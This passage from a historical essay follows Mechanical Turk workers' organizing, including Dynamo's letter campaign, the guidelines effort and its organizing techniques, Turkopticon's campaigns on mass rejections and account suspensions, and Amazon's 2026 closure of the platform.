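The campaign did best at getting press coverage, and it got a lot for about thirty letters and $60 of advertising. The Guardian ran a story on 3 December 2014, and The Verge, The Daily Beast and two European radio stations also covered the letters. Engadget's *Amazon's Mechanical Turk workers want to be treated like humans* reported that this was not a conventional protest and that many of the letter writers liked their jobs.

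Salehi and colleagues concluded that Turkers had achieved their goal of positive publicity. That seems fair for the first two points, since reporters described the writers as skilled people with lives outside the site. The request for better communication got less coverage. The Verge included it, along with Hamilton's story about the ignored messages, but Engadget's short article left it out. The Verge also prominently reported wages of $2 to $3 an hour. The coverage does not show that any requester later paid more or rejected less work.

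Some evidence suggests that Amazon answered people privately. When a Turker doubted that anyone would pay attention, an organizer wrote that two of them had "already emailed and received personal replies", and that the organizer had even got action on a request. Salehi and colleagues reproduce the message without saying who replied or what the action was. The claim calls for some caution because the organizer was trying to encourage a doubtful volunteer. But it is plausible, since a reply from an employee to whom Bezos had forwarded an email would fit Stone's account of how he handled complaints.

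The writers had also hoped for a public response from Bezos. Amazon had not responded when Engadget covered the campaign on 3 December, and neither Salehi and colleagues nor Panteli and colleagues report a public answer after that. Private replies may have solved individual problems, but they did not commit Amazon to anything for Turkers in general.

### Payment in India

The organizers' most substantial claim was that they had changed how Amazon paid Indian workers. Payment there had been a problem for years. Oneindia reported in May 2007 that Amazon had begun to let workers receive rupees, but the money came by cheque, while American Turkers could be paid electronically. According to Panteli and colleagues, the leader of the campaign's forum told participants that they had made Amazon switch from cheques to direct payment.

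Amazon made electronic payments available to Indian Turkers in March 2015, about five months after the campaign began and two months after it ended, so the letters could have influenced the decision. The change also matched one of the writers' specific requests, which makes that influence more plausible.

But the campaign was not the only possible cause. Indian workers had problems with payment long before the letters, and Amazon had already changed its arrangements for them once, in 2007, seven years before anyone organized on Dynamo. Bank transfers in another country also take time to set up, so Amazon may have begun before the first letter arrived. Panteli and colleagues report the forum leader's claim without testing it, and cite no statement from Amazon that connects the change to the campaign. They describe the campaign's overall effectiveness as inconclusive.

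Panteli and colleagues describe the news about India as an early success that increased support for the campaign, but by March the campaign had been over for two months. Perhaps people were still using the forum, or perhaps the organizers heard about the change before Amazon introduced it, in which case someone at the company may have been talking to them. The organizer who reported getting "action" wrote during the campaign and could have been referring to an early promise about India, though nothing in the message indicates this. The letters may have hastened the change, but the evidence does not support the claim that they made Amazon introduce it.

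The change did not extend to every country. Chávez (2024), in *The Impact of Gift Card Payments on MTurk Workers*, interviewed seven workers whom Amazon was still paying in gift cards because of where they lived.

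## How organizers kept the campaigns going, and what followed Dynamo

Both campaigns nearly failed before anyone outside Dynamo heard of them. Salehi and colleagues describe two dangers, stalling and friction. A campaign stalled when it lost momentum, usually because nobody knew what to do next or the next step was too much work for one person. Friction was criticism and ill feeling that blocked a campaign even while people were actively posting.

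Voting gave each campaign an enthusiastic start, but when members saw activity slow, they became less willing to spend unpaid time on something that looked likely to fail. Several Turkers volunteered to lead the work on the guidelines while they were angry about the fake reviews on Turkopticon. Weeks later the wiki was half-finished, with "TODO" notes throughout, and contributions had almost stopped. One Turker then spent twenty hours finishing the first draft, unpaid work worth $120 at the guidelines' own minimum rate.

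The letter campaign stalled at six letters after weeks of discussion. Its organizer wrote to the Dynamo team that "it seems no one is interested", and complained about a Turker who said they were doing it wrong but wouldn't say how to do it right. Some of the researchers knew journalists interested in online work and, with the group's permission, asked them for advice on publicity. One journalist's enthusiasm gave people a reason to continue. Regular emails won back people who had lost interest, and the team set a deadline for having all the letters ready for a journalist.

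### How friction started

Criticism often came from people who had just arrived or had kept quiet until then. Some threatened to withdraw their endorsement, and to tell their forum's members to do the same, unless the group made a particular change. These threats were serious because the guidelines needed support from rival forums to be accepted as the view of Turkers in general.

The worst recorded quarrel was about software downloads. The draft guidelines advised requesters on how to ask workers to install software, such as a screen recorder, although Amazon prohibited this. Two Turkers argued so fiercely about the paragraph that they derailed discussion of the whole document. According to Salehi and colleagues, one worker was disappointed that the draft did not comply with Amazon's terms. The message they quote is harder to interpret, since in it the worker also mocks Amazon's policy as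 a "five-year-old 'beta test'" and warns against tying the guidelines to it. The team separated this worker's specific complaint from a more general unhappiness with the document, and removed the subject from discussion. Version 1.1, which Turkopticon hosts, tells researchers that requiring downloads breaks Amazon's terms.

Trying to restart a stalled debate could cause friction. The team once suggested deleting the section under dispute, and the person who had written it objected. Friction could also lead to stalling, because people who expected criticism stopped proposing anything. One Turker called the process a "circular firing squad of infighting".

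### Four techniques

In the quarrel over downloads, the team asked the two Turkers whether a deadline would help. One agreed that they should finish soon, "if possible without unnecessary sacrifices". Salehi and colleagues call this "debates with deadlines". Members could argue about the date, but they agreed that debates should keep to it, and they began making concrete suggestions. A deadline does not establish who is right, and it may favor whoever has the most free time in the last few days.

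"Act and undo" meant doing a piece of work without waiting for agreement and offering to reverse it if others objected. As the deadline for the guidelines approached, nobody had started the section on violations, so the team drafted the three template complaint emails. Some Turkers were angry because they thought the procedure restricted what they could do. The Turker who had led the writing replied that Dynamo's aim should be to add to workers' rights and recourse, "not to limit/replace them". The team withdrew the claims that had caused offense, and work on the section continued.

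The third technique was to "produce hope". The team arranged for a major academic blog to publish the guidelines, which gave the drafters a reason to finish them. In the letter campaign, the organizer who told a doubter about personal replies was also producing hope. Organizers who need to keep volunteers hopeful will be tempted to exaggerate, so this technique depends heavily on their honesty.

The team would "reflect and propose" by restating a critic's complaint and suggesting a remedy that the critic could accept or refuse with a yes or no. Some Turkers accepted these proposals, while others found them inadequate and were prompted to find something better. When a supporter of the letters worried that publicity would attract lawmakers, the team invited him to help edit the campaign's goals and to write a letter about his concern. This kept him involved but did not reduce the risk he had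 described.

### Whether software could have done the work

Salehi and colleagues argue that this labor "could not have been written into software", because it required knowing the people involved and having their trust. Their best evidence is an incident on the wiki. A team member revised the guidelines without saying that others could undo her changes, since wiki software already lets anyone do that. A Turker disliked the revision but left it alone for fear of "stepping on toes". Work resumed once she said that she was open to reversing it.

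Building trust with the Turkers took a lot of time. Salehi talked with them at length, admitted her mistakes, and eventually became the only person who could edit the wiki's locked pages. She and her colleagues announced their edits beforehand so that people could object.

The claim is still somewhat too broad. Dynamo's software already subscribed voters to discussions, and it could easily have managed deadlines and reminders too. Language models can now restate an argument and draft a compromise, which software in 2014 could not do well. But Turkers would have had to trust whoever ran the model, and the researchers used their own contacts to help with publicity.

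The evidence for the techniques is also weak, because the researchers were studying an effort they were helping to run. They intervened in both campaigns and had no comparison group, and the other twenty ideas on Dynamo can't serve as one because they never became campaigns. Perhaps the guidelines succeeded mainly because one Turker gave up twenty hours, and the letters mainly because The Guardian covered them. In *online labor markets and the failure to compete*, Alkhatib admits that the team had "an ulterior motive", to get some kind of collective action to happen. The four techniques are practical advice from people who tried them, and nobody has tested them as methods.

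### The end of Dynamo

If the researchers were right that organizing needed this much personal attention, Dynamo could not last long without them. They maintained the site, wrote the update emails and calmed the arguments, with money from the National Science Foundation, the Open Society Foundation and a Stanford fellowship. But after the team submitted its paper to a conference, Alkhatib announced a move to a new project.

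According to Alkhatib, Amazon had disabled the registration HIT by November 2015, for reasons that are unclear. Existing members did not need to register again, but new workers could no longer join, and Turkers came and went so quickly that the site was bound to shrink.

It is also unclear when or why the site went offline. Harvard's *Is Amazon’s Mechanical Turk breaking down?* cites both Dynamo's page of letters and an article from March 2018, so the page may still have been online that spring, but a citation is weak evidence of that.

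### Daemo

Alkhatib's new project was to be a marketplace where workers set their own rules, including a minimum wage and the kinds of work they would do. Turkers had also used Dynamo to propose a worker-run marketplace. Researchers pursued a similar idea with Daemo, an open-source marketplace meant to be governed by its users.

*Boomerang* (2019) describes a rating system built for Daemo that gave people a reason to rate honestly. Requesters' next tasks went first to the workers they had rated highly, and workers saw the requesters they had rated highly at the top of their task lists. A requester who gave everyone top marks would therefore get poor workers back.

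*Crowd Guilds* (2016) proposed guilds in which workers would assess one another's reputations inside a marketplace. The guilds would also have had some authority over how the marketplace ran. Turkopticon and the forums, by contrast, operated outside Mechanical Turk, which made their information harder to find and large-scale action harder to organize.

Daemo still relied on Amazon, posting its projects on Mechanical Turk when it was short of workers. As a new marketplace, it had to attract workers and paying customers at the same time, and companies content with Amazon's rules had little reason to move to one where workers could set a minimum wage.

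### Turkopticon becomes an organization

Turkopticon took over the academic guidelines and their template emails. In its introduction to them, Turkopticon says that "the workers of Turkopticon" organized the project, which is reasonable because the site's maintainers and users had first suggested it. By then Turkopticon was changing from a review site into an organization that Turkers ran.

Irani started the change in 2019, after a decade of volunteers burning out from maintaining the site. She got a grant and invited everyone who had ever contributed to Turkopticon to a series of workshops. Forty workers took part. They decided to spend the money on training Turkers and their allies rather than on hiring a professional organizer. The first committee included workers from the United States, Britain and Venezuela, and only Turkers could vote on key decisions. A San Diego workers' center handled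 the money because the university was poorly set up to pay the workers.

The committee also moved the software from the university's servers to its own. Irani first tried teaching two Turkers to maintain it, but the code had so many layers that learning them would have taken years. Volunteer programmers from the Tech Workers Coalition, an activist group, eventually took over maintenance under the Turkers' direction. Turkopticon still needed outside experts and donations, but unlike Dynamo it had a group of workers who could keep it going after the founders stepped back.

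The committee also avoided some of the friction that Dynamo had faced. In 2020 it surveyed Turkers to find out what they already agreed on. It put off the question of a fair minimum wage, which was likely to cause conflict, and focused on mass rejections, where a requester refuses to pay for a whole batch of work. The overwhelming majority of respondents thought these were unfair.

### The campaign against mass rejections

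In 2021 the committee published a petition to Amazon to limit the damage to workers' approval ratings. The committee suggested counting no more than about ten rejections a day when a requester rejected everything. Under this rule, a worker with 400 approved HITs who had 80 rejected in one day would have kept a rating of 97.6% instead of falling to 83.3%. The demand was modest, since the requester could still have kept the work without paying for it. The organizers expected requesters to benefit too, because workers would be less afraid of accepting work from new requesters.

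A few thousand people signed. Organizers met with Amazon's staff several times and once brought a Turker whose rating had fallen so far that she could no longer work on the site. Krista Pawloski, one of the lead organizers, said that Amazon admitted the rejections were unfair but claimed it could not remove them from workers' records. Amazon ran the system that held those records, so it is hard to believe that removing them was technically impossible.

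In 2022 a requester called AI Insights rejected an entire batch of tasks, which showed how little protection workers had. It had a 99% approval rate when it posted the tasks, so careful workers had good reason to trust it. The day after the rejections, its rate fell to 5%. Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk* puts the batch at more than 75,000 tasks, while Irani counts 70,000 "penny tasks". If each task paid one cent, the batch was worth about $700, so the damage to workers' ratings probably mattered more than the lost pay.

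Amazon replied that it was "unable to mediate in disputes between Workers and Requesters". Six months later, its representatives told Turkopticon that the rejections had been a mistake caused by an error in the requester's code. One of them asked whether the organizers knew what name AI Insights was now using. Amazon still refused to compensate the workers. Irani writes that after three years of petitioning and meetings, the campaign had won neither of its demands, but she thinks it strengthened the relationships among organizers.

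### Suspended accounts

Turkopticon did better at getting suspended workers back onto the site. A suspended Turker could not take new jobs or withdraw money already earned. On 19 February 2024 an unusual number of people reported suspensions, and 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They’re Locked Out of Their Work* says Turkopticon heard from about 30 of them directly.

Organizers usually waited until a worker contacted Amazon, but this time they collected reports immediately and passed them on. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a research group that works with data workers, raised money for people who had lost income. Turkopticon then invited everyone affected to a video call, where they discovered that they had all done the same HIT. An organizer who knew the requester behind the HIT learned that Amazon had suspended the requester too.

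Accounts began to reopen on 1 March. Pawloski, writing for Turkopticon, called this a victory and credited pressure from workers and their allies. This is plausible, but Amazon had told 404 Media that it was looking into the suspensions, and it might have corrected a mistake on its own. Amazon never explained what had happened.

In another wave that year, Amazon suspended workers over problems with their Amazon Payments accounts. According to Krystal Kauffman, a lead organizer quoted in Computer Weekly, some workers followed bad advice and ended up with accounts that had none of their old qualifications. Even a short suspension could mean two weeks without pay, followed by late fees on bills.

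By Pawloski's count, Turkopticon helped more than 1,000 Turkers fix mistaken suspensions over several years. Amazon could reinstate people one at a time without changing any rules, which may be why this work succeeded when the campaign against mass rejections did not. Organizers also sent Amazon a weekly report on bad requesters. The reports helped workers, but Turkopticon was still doing some of Amazon's job, a complaint Irani had made about the old review site.

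In 2024 the committee decided to support data workers on all platforms, because many Turkers already used several and Mechanical Turk was no longer the main place where people labeled data for AI.

### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers in July 2026, according to *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (Abdullahi, 2026). News of the closure came on 25 August. Kauffman (2026) reports in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that only a fraction of users saw the yellow banner announcing it, and that most of the workers she encountered heard from one another. On 27 August, 34 days before the site closed on 30 September, Amazon sent a bulk email thanking people for their contributions and urging them to update their payment details.

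The banner on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave no reason for the closure beyond "an assessment". Pawloski was not surprised, and wrote in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* that Amazon had been quietly divesting for years while competitors such as Prolific and Appen took its business. Requesters had until 30 October to approve finished work and pay bonuses. AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026) reports that transaction records were to remain available until 28 January 2027.

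Kauffman had started on Mechanical Turk in 2015, when an illness forced her to work from home, and it became her full-time job. She rejects the argument that Turkers freely chose low pay, because she had no meaningful alternative. She writes that hundreds of thousands of people were losing a source of income. The number still earning money there was probably lower, since outside estimates of active workers in earlier years were much lower. But a month was very little time for those who depended on it to find other work.

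Pawloski began working on Mechanical Turk in 2008, tagging photographs while on maternity leave. She later said "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times in a day, and helped train software to find brick kilns in satellite images so that investigators could track child labor. Other Turkers looked at hundreds of disturbing images, including beheadings, to train YouTube's moderation software. She argues that there is nothing "artificial" about AI, because people like her taught the models what a human voice sounds like and how to interpret the world.

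Both women want the public to recognize this work, and Kauffman also wants Congress to protect the people who do it. She says lawmakers focus on what AI will do to conventional jobs and overlook the workers who train it. The United States still has no comprehensive federal law to protect these workers, and many former Turkers will look for the same kind of work on other platforms.
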